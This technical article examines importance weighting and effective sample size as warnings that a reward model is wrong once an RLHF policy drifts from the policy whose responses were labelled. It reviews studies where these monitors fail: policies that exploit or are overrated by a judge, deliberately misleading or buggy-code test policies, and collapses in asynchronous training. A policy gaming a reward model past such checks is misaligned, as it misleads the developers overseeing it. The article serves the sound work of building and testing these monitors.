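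The variance rule is usually the more relevant of the two for a warning, because the developer needs a standard error to distinguish a real error from noise. If the residuals have standard deviation σ and their size is unrelated to the weights, the standard error of the weighted residual is about σ/√ESS. Detecting a mean error of 0.1σ at two standard errors then requires an ESS of 400, or 400 × exp(2 KL) labels. That is 3,000 labels at 1 nat, 160,000 at 3 nats and 8.8 million at 5 nats. A developer with 100,000 held-out labels can detect an error of this size up to about 2.8 nats, or 55 tokens at 0.05 nats per token.

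Too few labels also tend to hide the reward model's errors, as could happen in the example with types A and B. Li and colleagues explain that this generally happens because the draws with most of the weight have not yet appeared.

### Drift is cheap to measure

The size of the drift is much easier to estimate than the harm it does. The developer can estimate the KL divergence without labels by sampling responses from the current policy, computing their log-probabilities under both the current policy and the labelling policy, and averaging the differences. When the divergence is 10 nats, log w has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 1,000 responses give an estimate with a standard error of 0.14 nats. An RLHF run with a KL penalty against the labelling policy already computes these log-probabilities.

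The weighted residual uses w itself instead of log w, so a log weight of 10 becomes a factor of about 22,000. It also requires labels, and samples from the target distribution have none. These samples are easy to draw here, whereas in most applications of importance sampling, drawing from the target is difficult or impossible.

Estimating the KL divergence by reweighting the old responses would lose this advantage. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that such an estimate is likely to be unreliable in the same cases as the estimate it is meant to check. A developer who uses fresh samples can know quite precisely that the policy has drifted by 10 nats, and so that the weighted residual is useless, but still not know whether the reward model is wrong.

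### What the remedies give up

Most remedies replace w with some less extreme function φ(w). Shen and colleagues show that, apart from a constant factor, averaging with weights φ(w) is the same as averaging over a different distribution, proportional to μ × φ(w). The estimate is less noisy, but it describes the reward model's error on outputs from that distribution, not from the policy being trained.

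In the toy language it is possible to say exactly which policy that is. The table is for 100-token responses.

| Weight | With 50 A's | With 70 A's | ESS as a fraction of n | Policy evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00016 | 3,700 | 1 in 2.8 million | 70% A |
| Token ratios clipped to 0.8–1.2 | 0.13 | 430 | 2.0% | 60% A |
| Square root of w | 0.013 | 61 | 1.4% | 60% A |
| Geometric mean of token ratios | 0.92 | 1.09 | 99.8% | 50.2% A |

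**Clipping** limits each ratio to a fixed range. In their paper on *COPC*, a method for training on outdated responses, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that estimating future rewards with clipped token ratios gives the value of an intermediate policy, whose probabilities are proportional to μ times the clipped ratio. Suppose the reward model overrates only responses with at least 65 A's. These make up about 88% of the current policy's responses but only 18% of the intermediate policy's, so the clipped estimate misses most of the failure.

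Capping the whole-response weight has a similar effect. In the two-type example, a cap of 4 halves the correction from −0.16 to −0.08. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) discuss a rule that caps each weight at √n times the average weight. The cap rises with the sample size n, so the bias eventually disappears, but they found the bias larger than necessary in samples of realistic size.

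**Self-normalizing** does not change which policy the estimate describes. For residuals between −1 and 1, Sanz-Alonso and Wang bound both the estimate's small-sample bias and its mean squared error by 4(1 + χ²)/n. This bound still grows with length because χ² does. If one response has nearly all the weight, the estimate is approximately that response's residual.

**Flattening** raises w to a power α between 0 (all labels count equally) and 1 (the original weights). Some methods for retraining reward models also do this. Under the normal approximation, the ESS fraction becomes exp(−2α² KL). At a KL of 10 nats with α = 0.5, 100,000 labels have an ESS of about 670, but the estimate then describes a blend halfway between the two policies.

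Shen and colleagues combine a power with an exponential that suppresses large weights. Their training runs stayed stable when they split a single batch of responses across 64 successive updates. However, training can be stable without an accurate estimate of the current policy's value, and the same weights would make a poor monitor. With the settings they use for responses that score above average, a response with w = 8 gets a weight of about 0.00000005. In the two-type example, this would remove the only responses that reveal the reward model's error.

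**Relative weights** replace w with w/(αw + 1 − α), which cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the weight of 8 becomes 4.7 and the correction shrinks from −0.16 to −0.09. These weights would be correct if a tenth of the labelled responses came from the current policy. Adding some labelled responses from the current policy to the old ones can therefore limit the weights without introducing bias.

**Per-token ratios** avoid the product by treating each token separately. Shen and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product with 1 + Σ(ρ_t − 1). The approximation holds only when the policies are close over the whole response. In the toy language, it would give a response with 70 A's a weight of 17 instead of 3,700. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise for reweighting training examples, in which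 all the tokens in a block share one weight. This shortens the product but loses detail within each block.

**The geometric mean** of the token ratios, w^(1/T), is flattening with α = 1/T. It looks excellent in the table because it barely reweights the responses. It also treats lengths inconsistently. If the average log ratio is 0.05 per token, the correct weight is 148 for a 100-token response and 485 million for a 400-token one, but both get a geometric mean of 1.05. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) also argues that dividing by length undermines the correctness of the weights. This inconsistency is a serious flaw in a monitor because reward models often fail by overrating long answers.

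### Weights on a summary of the response

A different approach is to reweight a few features of the response instead of its exact wording. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, developed this for settings such as recommendation, where a policy may choose among thousands of items. In their experiments, the error of inverse propensity weighting rose more than 300-fold when the number of actions grew from 10 to 5,000. The doubly robust estimator also deteriorated. They replaced w with

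w(e) = (probability of summary e under π) / (probability of summary e under μ),

where e might be a film's genre or, for text, a response's length and format.

Suppose the summary records only whether a response contains an apology, and 5% of μ's responses do, compared with 50% of π's. The weights are 10 for responses with an apology and 0.53 for the rest, and the ESS is 19% of n whether responses have 20 tokens or 2,000. The developer can estimate both shares by counting apologies in unlabelled samples from the two policies, without using token probabilities. The method works even if μ could never have written some of π's responses, as long as it wrote others with the same summary.

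The estimate is unbiased only if the summary captures everything about the response that affects the reward. For the weighted residual, it is enough that responses to the same prompt with the same summary have the same average residual under both policies. If apologies accompanied useful answers under the old policy but replace them under the new one, the weights transfer the wrong residuals. Saito and Joachims show that the bias grows with how much the response affects the reward beyond what the summary captures, and with the difference between the policies. A more detailed summary reduces the bias but increases the variance again, and they found that leaving out some features can reduce the total error.

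It is hard to choose a summary for a warning before anyone knows which feature the policy will exploit. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) learns the summary from data, using the intermediate outputs of a trained reward model, and reports better estimates than with predefined features on synthetic and real data. Using the suspect reward model for this seems risky, because if it fails by not representing some feature, such as whether a citation is real, a summary taken from its intermediate outputs may leave out that feature too.

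### The shape of the tail

The developer also needs to know when the largest weights have made an estimate unreliable. Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. With n weights, they use the top 20% or the top 3√n, whichever is fewer, so 10,000 labels would mean fitting to the 300 largest weights. The fitted shape parameter, k, describes how slowly the tail falls off.

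If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual standard errors apply once the sample is large enough. Between 0.5 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean exists, so the estimate still converges, though it can jump whenever a new extreme weight appears. The standard error computed from any one dataset is still finite, but it is a poor guide to how far off the estimate might be. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about 10 times as many samples instead of the usual 4. The figure of 10 applies after Vehtari and colleagues' smoothing step, which replaces the largest weights with values expected from the fitted distribution.

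"Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling" recommends a warning when k exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) for sample sizes n below about 2,000. Its rule of thumb for the minimum sample size is 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 10 billion at 0.9. It also suggests fitting the tail of the weight multiplied by the quantity of interest. For a reward model, that quantity is the residual, and a huge weight does less damage if the residual is nearly zero.

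If responses have a maximum length and the developer samples from the language model's full distribution, the weights have finite variance, because there are finitely many possible responses and therefore a largest weight. But this limit can be too large to help in practice. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples in up to 1,024 dimensions, using distributions for which the weights had a known upper limit. By 128 dimensions, only a few weights were practically different from zero. At 1,024 dimensions, the upper limit was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far larger than any weight in the sample, and the estimates behaved as if there were no limit. Adding tokens has much the same effect as adding dimensions.

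For normally distributed log weights and 10,000 labels, a rough calculation gives a k near 0.4 at 1 nat, rising to the warning threshold of 0.7 a little above 2 nats. At 0.05 nats per token, k would reach that threshold after about 45 tokens, close to the limit of 55 from the ESS calculation.

The fit uses only the weights in the dataset, so it can miss a type of response that is absent. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which almost every draw has a weight of 1/2 and one very rare outcome has an enormous weight. Vehtari and colleagues accept that such cases are possible but report that they have not seen one in practice, except with very small samples. The earlier example of a style that μ uses once in a million responses and π uses half the time is similar. Most datasets of 100,000 labels would contain only weights near 0.5, so the tail would look thin and only the average weight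 would reveal the problem.

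## Does a healthy effective sample size mean the estimate can be trusted?

The ESS can be at its highest when the labelled data contain little of what the current policy writes. Suppose responses are of type A or B, and the labelling policy writes B once in 10,000 responses, while the current policy writes it 80% of the time. About 90% of datasets with 1,000 labelled responses will contain no B. In those datasets, every response has a weight of about 0.2. Because the weights are equal, the ESS is 1,000, or 100% of n, but the weighted residual covers only a fifth of the current policy's output.

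| | No B among 1,000 labels | One B among 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 1.05 |
| Average weight | 0.2 | 8.2 |

A single B has a weight of 8,000, so a dataset that contains one has an ESS of about 1. This dataset is more informative than the one without a B because it has at least one label of the kind that matters, but its ESS is almost a thousand times lower.

### Checking the average weight

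The average weight should be close to 1, so a value of 0.2 reveals the problem. When a dataset misses part of the current policy's output, the average weight is roughly the share of that output the dataset covers. In the earlier case of a 10-nat drift and 22,000 labels, the average would typically be about 0.3.

The developer has to compute the average before normalizing the weights. Self-normalized weights average exactly 1 in every dataset, including one with no B.

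Samples from the current policy provide another check. In the example, they would give a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, whereas the equal weights on the old data suggest that the two policies are nearly the same. A discrepancy this large means that the old data are missing responses the current policy often produces.

Both checks work poorly when the missing responses are a small share of the current policy's output. Suppose the current policy uses some exploit in 5% of its responses and the labelling policy used it in 0.1%. The reward model overrates the exploit by a full point and is accurate otherwise, so its mean error is −0.05. A set of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of containing no example of the exploit. In that case, the ESS is 100% and the estimated error is zero. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, and the average weight of 0.95 would not stand out among real weights, which vary from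 response to response.

### What the formula leaves out

More labels would solve that problem, but the ESS would still overstate the estimate's precision. With 10,000 labels, the dataset contains about ten examples of the exploit and the ESS is about 2,900. Labeling just 210 fresh responses from the current policy would give the same precision, because they would also contain about ten examples.

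The discrepancy comes from how statisticians derived the formula. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) starts from the intended meaning of ESS, which compares the variance of the weighted estimate with the variance of an average over fresh samples. That comparison depends on the quantity being estimated, but the usual formula drops a term for the relationship between the weights and that quantity, so it gives the same answer for every quantity. If the responses with the largest weights also have the most unusual residuals, as in the exploit example, the ESS is too high. It can also be too low, as in the earlier example with types A and B, where 100 labels have an ESS of 16 but are worth about 56 fresh ones because most of the current policy's responses share the same residual.

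Elvira and colleagues list other defects in the ESS formula. It ignores the bias of the self-normalized estimate, so the ESS can be high even when that bias is large. The ESS never falls below 1, even if the true variance is infinite. The formula also uses only the weights, so any procedure that makes them equal raises the ESS to n, even if the sample is one response repeated n times.

An ordinary standard error has a similar weakness. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes cases where the sample variance looks reliable while the estimate is far too low.

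### A benchmark with stabilized weights

Landesberg and Narayan encountered this problem with real text. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and kept the 4,961 with complete token probabilities. The labelling policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and four other policies answered the same prompts.

| Policy | How it differs from the labelling policy | Raw ESS | Stabilized ESS |
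|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Random seed only | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Prompted | Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Premium | Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Unhelpful | Told to confuse and mislead the user | 0.4% | 84.6% |

GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and these "oracle" scores stood in for the true reward. GPT-4.1 nano, a judge about 16 times cheaper, stood in for the reward model. Twelve of the 13 estimators first calibrated the judge by fitting an increasing curve from its scores to the oracle scores on a sample of the labelling policy's responses. Some versions also adjusted for response length. Each estimator was run 1,250 times, varying the number of prompts, the share with oracle labels and the random seed.

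The weights were stabilized by replacing each one with a value that depended only on the response's judge score, blending several versions to reduce the variance, and rescaling the result to average 1. The effective sample size (ESS) rose from under 1% to over 80% for the three policies that were not clones. The table shows how well the estimators performed with the stabilized weights.

| Estimator | Root-mean-square error | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
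|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized, raw weights | 0.160 | 38.3% |
| Weighted, stabilized | 0.025 | 47.1% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 0.046 | 78.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized, adjusted for length | 0.026 | 94.1% |
| Direct method on fresh responses, adjusted for length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

Guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so weighting was no better than chance even with stabilized weights.

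The high ESS explains much of this. A weighted average can differ from the unweighted one by at most the standard deviation of the weights times the standard deviation of the rewards. An ESS of 95.4% means that the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.22, so the estimate had to stay within 0.22 reward standard deviations of the average reward for the labelling policy's responses, regardless of what the prompted policy wrote. An estimator that produces nearly the same estimate for every policy cannot rank them. Its small root-mean-square error is consistent with this explanation, because it excludes the unhelpful policy and the other policies were presumably similar in quality.

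By default, the procedure caps the variance of the weights at 1, which guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50% of the actual sample size, whatever the data.

The problem was visible in the raw weights, which had an ESS below 1% for all three policies and extremely heavy tails. Landesberg and Narayan report a tail index, which is the reciprocal of the Pareto shape k from the previous section. Converted to k, their values were 0.9 for the clone and between 1.8 and 7.7 for the others, all above the recommended limit of 0.7. After stabilization, k was below 0.1 for every policy. A developer should therefore compute ESS and k on the raw weights, before any smoothing.

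The clone's raw ESS should have been 100% but was 26%. If the noise is normally distributed, this corresponds to roughly 1.2 nats of noise in the log weight of a whole response. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the noise comes from variation between calls to the commercial interface, rounding errors and mismatched tokenization. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much these errors affect the results for the other policies and how much is due to real differences between the policies.

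The doubly robust result is weaker evidence about the weighted residual than it seems, because the correction in this experiment compared two fits of the calibrated judge, one using all the labels and one leaving some out, rather than oracle labels with predictions. Those fits nearly agree even where the judge is badly wrong, so the correction could not have revealed the judge's errors. With raw weights, the correction mostly added noise. With stabilized weights, it did almost nothing, so the estimate was nearly the same as the direct method's.

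The direct method did so well because the judge's errors were similar across most of the policies. Nobody had optimized any of the policies against the judge, so the benchmark omits the case where the direct method is most likely to fail.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure of weighting with a lower limit on the standard error:

SE ≥ (σ_T/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²_T).

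Here T is any group of responses that the current policy favours. The current policy produces a response in T with probability α, and the labelling policy does so with probability β. σ_T is the smallest standard deviation of label noise for any response in T. The last term measures how unequal the weights are within T, where χ²_T is the variance of those weights after rescaling them to average 1 within T.

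In the proof, weighting a label multiplies its noise by the weight, so the variance of one weighted label is at least σ_T² times the average of w² over all responses, with responses outside T counted as zero. That average equals (α²/β)(1 + χ²_T). The same lower bound applies to the weighted residual, because subtracting a fixed prediction from a label does not change its noise.

In the example with the rare type B, let T be all responses of type B. Then α = 0.8, β = 0.0001 and χ²_T = 0, so the coverage term α/√β is 80. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 1,000 labels is at least 0.51. Reducing this bound to 0.02 takes 640,000 labels, of which about 64 would be of type B. The bound applies to the average standard error over possible datasets, and the standard error computed from a dataset with no type B responses would be far smaller. The bound becomes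 zero if any response in T has a noiseless label, as it would if a deterministic gold model provided the labels.

*Target-typicality coverage* (TTC) is the share of the old responses whose average negative log-probability per token under the current policy falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is set so that 90% of the current policy's own responses fall below it. TTC needs no labels. In the toy language with 100 tokens, the cut-off corresponds to at least 64 A's, and only 0.3% of the labelling policy's responses have that many.

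On the benchmark, the TTC was 49% for the prompted policy, 26% for the unhelpful one and 19% for the premium one. It was 80% for the clone, although two identical policies should give 90%. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on weighting when the TTC is below 70%. They chose that threshold for datasets of about 5,000 prompts and quality differences of about 0.02. No policy fell between 49% and 80%, so their results would fit any threshold in that range.

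They attribute the failure to missing coverage rather than to unequal weights, but most of the inflation in the standard error must come from unequal weights within T. They report that the two terms together inflate it by 24 to 61 times, yet with α = 0.9, a TTC between 19% and 49% gives a coverage term of only 1.3 to 2.1. The prompted policy also had the best coverage of the three and the largest inflation. At the TTC threshold of 0.7, the coverage term is 1.08, which by itself would barely inflate the standard error.

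A high TTC can also be misleading. Suppose the toy language is reversed, so that the labelling policy picks A 70% of the time and the current policy picks it half the time. Every response of a given length is then equally likely under the current policy, so all the old responses fall within the cut-off and the TTC is 100%. But the ESS for 100 tokens is about 1 in 37 million. The TTC can therefore miss drift towards more varied outputs, so the raw ESS is still needed alongside it.

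Landesberg and Narayan also ran a simulation with exact weights to rule out errors in the probabilities. For moderate and large policy changes, the TTC fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The weighting error grew 20- to 50-fold, while the direct method's error stayed at about 0.01. The reward in this simulation depended only on the first token, so weights based on that token alone would have avoided the growth with length. The simulation therefore shows how irrelevant tokens ruin the weights, but it doesn't show that every form of reweighting must fail.

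### The audit with oracle labels

The most successful check in the study used no importance weights. For each policy, Landesberg and Narayan took oracle labels on some of its own responses, subtracted the calibrated judge's predictions, and tested whether the mean residual was zero. The clone, prompted and premium policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the judge greatly overrated its responses. This error did not change the policy's rank, but it made the policy's estimated value much too high.

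Because the audit uses fresh labels, it needs neither density ratios nor overlap between the policies.

A second experiment, on short programming problems, included a harder case than a deliberately misleading policy. The labelling policy was GPT-4o, whose programs passed the unit tests 87.4% of the time, and the judge was GPT-4o mini, which predicted the chance that a program would pass. When GPT-4o mini also wrote the programs, 80.9% passed and the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006). Subtracting the residual from the pass rate implies that the calibrated judge had estimated about 87.4%, so it missed the entire difference between the two models. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a model judging its own work.

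A policy that instructed GPT-4o to write buggy code also failed the audit, with a mean residual of −0.28. The judge scored almost a third of its programs below the 10th percentile of the labelling policy's scores, where the calibration had little data.

The test checks only the average residual, so it misses a judge that overrates some of a policy's responses and underrates others by the same amount. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the residuals separately for different ranges of the judge's score. They changed the audited policies through prompting or by using a different model, so their experiments don't show how early the audit would detect a policy trained to exploit the judge.

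### When the weights depend only on rank

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses from the labelling policy, optimizes against a reward model without producing such extreme weights. Suppose a labelled response scores higher than a fraction F of the labelling policy's responses to the same prompt, and no two responses have the same score. Its weight is

w = N × F^(N−1).

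The response wins if all N − 1 competitors score lower, which has probability F^(N−1). It could have been any of the N draws, so this probability is multiplied by N. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version of this formula that allows for repeated responses. They estimate F by scoring extra unlabelled samples, so they need no token probabilities.

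The weight cannot exceed N, however long the response is. A type of response with a weight of 8,000, like B in the first example, can therefore occur only if N is at least 8,000.

Since F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the labelling policy, the formula gives an average w² of N²/(2N − 1), so the ESS fraction is (2N − 1)/N². The KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | ESS as a fraction of n | Expected ESS with 3,973 labels |
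|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 3,973 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 23% | 931 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.1% | 123 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 0.78% | 31 |

At N = 256, the effective sample size is about 1/128 of the number of labels. At the same KL divergence, the normal approximation for ordinary policy drift gives about 1/9,000, because it puts no upper limit on the weights.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with three small language models and two reward models. They stored 512 responses to each of 3,973 problems and revealed whether the answer was correct for only one response per problem. The measured ESS fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. The value at N = 256 is below the theoretical 31 because estimating each rank from the other 511 responses lowers the expected ESS to about 23.

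They compared the direct method, weighting alone and the doubly robust estimator over 500 repetitions, each with a different set of revealed labels. For the direct method, they calibrated the reward model's scores on 3,500 separate problems. The table gives the results at N = 256, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward model | Language model | Bias of direct method | RMSE, weighting | RMSE, doubly robust | Coverage of doubly robust 95% intervals |
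|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma 2 2B | 0.097 | 0.156 | 0.102 | 90% |
| OASST | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.029 | 0.179 | 0.079 | 88% |
| OASST | Qwen3.5 4B | 0.018 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 85% |
| Skywork | Gemma 2 2B | 0.041 | 0.172 | 0.064 | 89% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.013 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 75% |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5 4B | 0.015 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 78% |

The doubly robust estimator was far more precise than weighting alone and had almost no bias. The direct method had a smaller total error in all six cases because its bias was smaller than the noise in the doubly robust correction, but its 95% intervals never contained the true value.

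This correction uses real labels, unlike the one in the Chatbot Arena benchmark, so it tests the weighted residual directly. When the correction is used as a warning, the signal is the direct method's bias and the noise is approximately the spread of the doubly robust estimate. The signal is about equal to the noise in the first row and smaller in the rest, so one dataset of this size would usually fail to show, at two standard errors, that the reward model was wrong.

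Larger errors are easier to find. In a simulation with 4,096 labels, Schweisthal and colleagues made the reward model overrate a group of poor responses that the labelling policy gave 4% of the time. At N = 256, selection favoured those responses and the true reward fell sharply. The direct method overestimated the true reward by 0.369, about three times the standard error of the doubly robust estimate. The old labels were enough to reveal this severe over-optimization because they included the responses that caused it.

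The intervals on GSM8K were too narrow at large N, and this affected decisions. For Qwen3.5 4B with the OASST reward model, every N above 1 reduced accuracy, and N = 256 lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the N with the highest doubly robust estimate was harmful in 73% of repetitions. A more cautious rule, which left N at 1 unless a lower confidence bound showed an improvement, reduced this to 14%. The same rule with weighting alone made a harmful choice in 1% of repetitions, but because its intervals were much wider, it also missed more of the improvement in cases where a larger N helped.

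These rank-based weights apply only to best-of-N selection from the labelling policy. Reinforcement learning can make a response far more likely than expected from its rank, and the resulting weights have no comparable limit. The method could still be useful before training. A developer could use held-out labels and unlabelled samples from the labelling policy to check whether the reward model's errors grow under mild selection, with N small enough to leave hundreds of effective labels.

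## Does effective sample size fall before training goes wrong?

Several groups compute the effective sample size (ESS) at every step of reinforcement learning, and some report that it falls shortly before training collapses. But their density ratios don't compare the two policies that matter for a reward model.

### Two gaps

Generating responses takes much of the time in a reinforcement learning run. To avoid waiting for them, many developers train asynchronously, with one program (the sampler) generating responses while another (the trainer) updates the model. The sampler's copy of the model is then a few updates old. The *batch gap* is the difference between the policy that generated a batch of responses and the policy the trainer is updating with them. The *labelling gap* is the difference between the labelling policy, μ, and the current policy, π. The density ratio has the same formula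 for both gaps, but a different policy in the denominator.

The batch gap closes whenever the sampler receives new weights, but the labelling gap closes only when the developer collects new labels. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the parameters have moved. If a policy moved steadily in one direction for 400 updates, the labelling gap at the end would be about 1,600 times as large, in nats, as a batch gap of ten updates. If each update moved it in a random direction instead, the ratio would be about 40.

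*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes the slower, linear growth in KL. Its method reuses old responses in training. Because the ESS of n responses is at most about n × exp(−KL), the method makes each stored response's priority decay exponentially with age. Without this decay, reusing high-priority responses made performance worse.

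If the sampler receives new weights after every update, there is almost no batch gap, so ESS can stay near 100% throughout training, however far the policy drifts from the one whose responses people labelled.

### Falling ESS before a collapse

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems. A response earned a reward only if its final answer matched the answer key. Each batch had 512 responses, generated by versions of the model up to ten updates old. The researchers weighted each response by its whole-response density ratio, capped at 8, and computed the ESS from the uncapped ratios.

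The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. After that, the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer rose steeply, and both the reward and the accuracy on 500 held-out problems dropped. The same sequence occurred with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, with responses up to 12 updates old.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the model. When the ESS is close to 1, a single response determines most of the update. The resulting jump widens the batch gap, which makes the weights in the next batch more unequal.

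Their remedy is to take smaller steps when the ESS is low. With the usual optimizers for language models, a common rule is that a batch k times larger allows a learning rate √k times higher. They replace the batch size in this rule with the ESS:

η_eff = η × √(ρ_off / ρ_on),

where η is the normal learning rate, ρ_off is the current ESS as a fraction of the batch, and ρ_on is the same fraction when the sampler is up to date. If the fraction falls from 1 to 0.25, the learning rate halves. They also subtract a constant from every reward, chosen to minimize the noise in the weighted gradient. Each change improved stability separately, and the combination worked best.

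| Task | Maximum age in updates | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, asynchronous with both changes | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| Mathematics with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

The reference value ρ_on was 1.0 for the first two tasks but only 0.55 for mathematics with tools, where responses could have up to 12,288 tokens. An ESS of 55% was therefore normal in that task even with an up-to-date sampler, because the two programs compute slightly different probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan's clone had a similar problem, with an ESS of 26%. An alarm threshold therefore has to be set relative to the ESS expected when the sampler is up to date.

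The study shows the order of events in example runs, but it does not measure how many steps before a collapse the ESS falls, or how often it falls without a collapse. A healthy ESS also did not guarantee good learning. A run with a tenth of the learning rate had a similar ESS to the run with both changes, but learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy.

Other signals may also help predict a collapse. *GAC* (2026) reports that before a collapse, successive gradients keep pointing in similar directions. In its experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at about step 220 with a staleness of 8, step 150 with 16, and step 130 with 32. Comparing this signal with the ESS on the same runs would be useful.

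### A sampler that stays at the starting point

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) ran a more precise test in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps while the sampler kept the model's initial weights. This is still a batch gap, but it resembles the labelling gap because one policy stays fixed while the other moves away from it.

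They used a separate density ratio for each token, capped at 2, and computed the ESS over tokens. They measured the damage as the KL divergence between each model and one trained on up-to-date samples, divided by the typical KL divergence between two independent runs with up-to-date samples. A result of 1 therefore matches ordinary variation between runs.

The ESS fell below one half at step 11. The normal approximation had predicted step 14, because under it the ESS reaches one half when the average log ratio is −0.35 per token. The actual average at the crossing was −0.15. A few tokens had very large ratios, which lowered the ESS faster than the approximation predicted.

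Importance weighting began to fail at the same step. The difference from normal training was 1.4 times ordinary variation at step 10, 24 times at step 20 and 152 times at step 30. By step 40, accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training and 57.6% with up-to-date samples. Monitoring the ESS would therefore have revealed the problem many steps before the worst damage, but not before the damage began.

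Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a feedback loop. Training on outdated responses biases the update, the biased update moves the policy further from the sampler, and the larger gap makes the next update more biased. Importance weighting removes much of this bias while the ratios are moderate. Once many ratios exceed the cap, part of the bias returns and the loop resumes.

The discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) method copies the trainer's weights to the sampler when the effective sample size falls below one half. It also ignores tokens whose ratios have moved too far in the direction the update is pushing them, and it corrects for numerical differences between the trainer and the sampler. Three runs each copied the weights once, at steps 20, 35 and 36, and their final accuracy averaged 51.9%. Without the copying, two of the three runs ended less accurate than the untrained model.

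The usual measure of drift did not reveal those two collapses. Li and colleagues computed the KL divergence on prefixes (partial responses) written by the initial model, and it stayed within the range of runs that were still learning. When they measured drift on the trained model's own responses, about 90% of the divergence came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. The policy had moved to responses that the initial model rarely began, so comparing next-token probabilities on the initial model's text could not reveal the change. A developer who measures the labelling gap on old labelled responses could miss a change for the same reason.

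The evidence for the threshold itself is weaker. The main comparison, between copying at an ESS of one half and never copying, shows that copying helps but not that the threshold marks the best moment to do it. With ordinary importance weighting, one of three runs still collapsed despite copying at the same threshold. In a more realistic test, where the sampler received new weights after every step and was never more than four versions behind, DLC reached 55.9%. It reached 55.3% with an added rule that regenerated any response with an ESS below one half, which affected only 0.3% of responses.

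Li and colleagues also tested the learning-rate rule from *Stable Asynchrony* on an 8-billion-parameter model with the fixed sampler. The rule reached 42.6%, compared with 51.0% for ordinary importance weighting, in a single run of each. It may have done poorly because smaller steps only slow the growth of the gap between the policy and the sampler, and a fixed sampler is never updated to close it.

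### ESS as a control signal

Two other methods adjust the training objective according to the ESS. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) caps each token's weight at the ESS of the token ratios in its batch. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the batch, with a strength of one minus the ESS. An ESS of 80%, for example, caps the weights at 0.8 and sets the penalty's strength to 0.2.

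They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model whose sampler used lower numerical precision than its trainer. With GRPO, a standard training method that limits the ratios to a fixed range, the reward peaked at 0.54 at step 16 and stayed below 0.1 from step 27 onward. With the limits based on effective sample size, it peaked at 0.55 and stayed above 0.49 up to step 35, the last step they show. Each result comes from one run.

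The same method failed when the sampler used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely. The reward peaked at step 13 and then collapsed, as it did with GRPO. The recorded probabilities did not include the temperature, so the ESS could not reflect the difference between the policies.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) instead raises each whole-response weight to a power α between 0 and 1, the flattening described earlier. For each prompt, it uses the largest α that keeps the ESS at 85% or more of the number of responses. Suppose a prompt has eight responses, seven with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 8. The ESS is 3.2, below the target of 6.8. An α of 0.44 reaches the target by reducing the largest weight from 8 to 2.5.

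With responses up to 32 updates old, TETPO averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 42.3% for the next-best method. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 18.5% and 16.2%. The density ratios were only approximate because the calculation did not account for the sampler discarding unlikely tokens.

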